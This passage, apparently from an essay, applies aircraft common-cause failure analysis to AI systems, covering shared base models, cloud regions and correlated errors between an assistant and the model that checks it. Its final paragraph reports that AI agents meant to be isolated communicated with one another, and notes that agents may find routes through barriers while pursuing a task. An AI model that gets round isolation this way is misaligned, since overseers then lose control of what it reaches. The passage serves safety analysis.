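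Software boundaries also change much faster than those of an aircraft. A wheel well stays in the same place for decades, but a programmer can give an assistant a new credential in a minute. A supplier can also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Tunctürk and colleagues did not specify dated versions of two of their models, so someone repeating the test later could be using different ones. A company might choose two checking services because they run on different base models, then lose that advantage when one supplier switches to the model the other uses.

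Software is easier to inspect than an aircraft. A program can read the system's settings every night and rebuild the table of dependencies, while mechanics have to remove panels to survey an aircraft. But the program will find only the dependencies that appear in the settings, and a supplier's choice of cloud region may not appear there.

A pipe union belongs to one zone, but the assistant in the example belongs to four groups, and this overlap reduces the number of pairs that grouping can rule out. A system with 40 parts has 780 pairs. Ten separate groups of four would leave only 60 to examine, but if all 40 parts also run in the same cloud region, that group contains all 780 pairs again. For large groups, it makes more sense to consider the failure of the shared thing once than to work through the pairs.

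Overlapping groups also complicate the calculation. Bao and colleagues describe a method from 2012 that gives each group its own beta factor and adds the contributions. If 50% of the checking model's failures came from the base model it shares with the assistant and 5% from the cloud region they share, 55% of its failures would have shared causes. Using this method requires an estimate of each fraction.

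A more serious problem is that the most important dependency may not be on the list. If the company used a GPT model as its assistant and a Claude model as its checker, the table would list two different base models and would not group them together. Yet Hossain and colleagues found that such models often make the same mistakes. An inspector can see that two pipes pass through the same compartment, but AI companies seldom publish their training data in enough detail for anyone to see what two models share.

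The analyst can test both models on the same cases and treat them as a group if their errors coincide, even if she cannot explain why. This takes many cases, because accurate models make few mistakes. With 400 cases, Hossain and colleagues could only narrow the correlation between errors to a range of 0.42 to 0.68, so a checker could be missing from about half to 70% of the assistant's mistakes.

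Finally, unlike leaking fuel in an aircraft, an attacker looks for ways through the barriers between parts of an AI system, and a capable agent may do so while pursuing its task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. Analysts studying an aircraft can reasonably ignore a route that leaking fluid would almost never take, but those studying an AI system can't ignore an unlikely route between two parts if an attacker could find it once and then use it every time.
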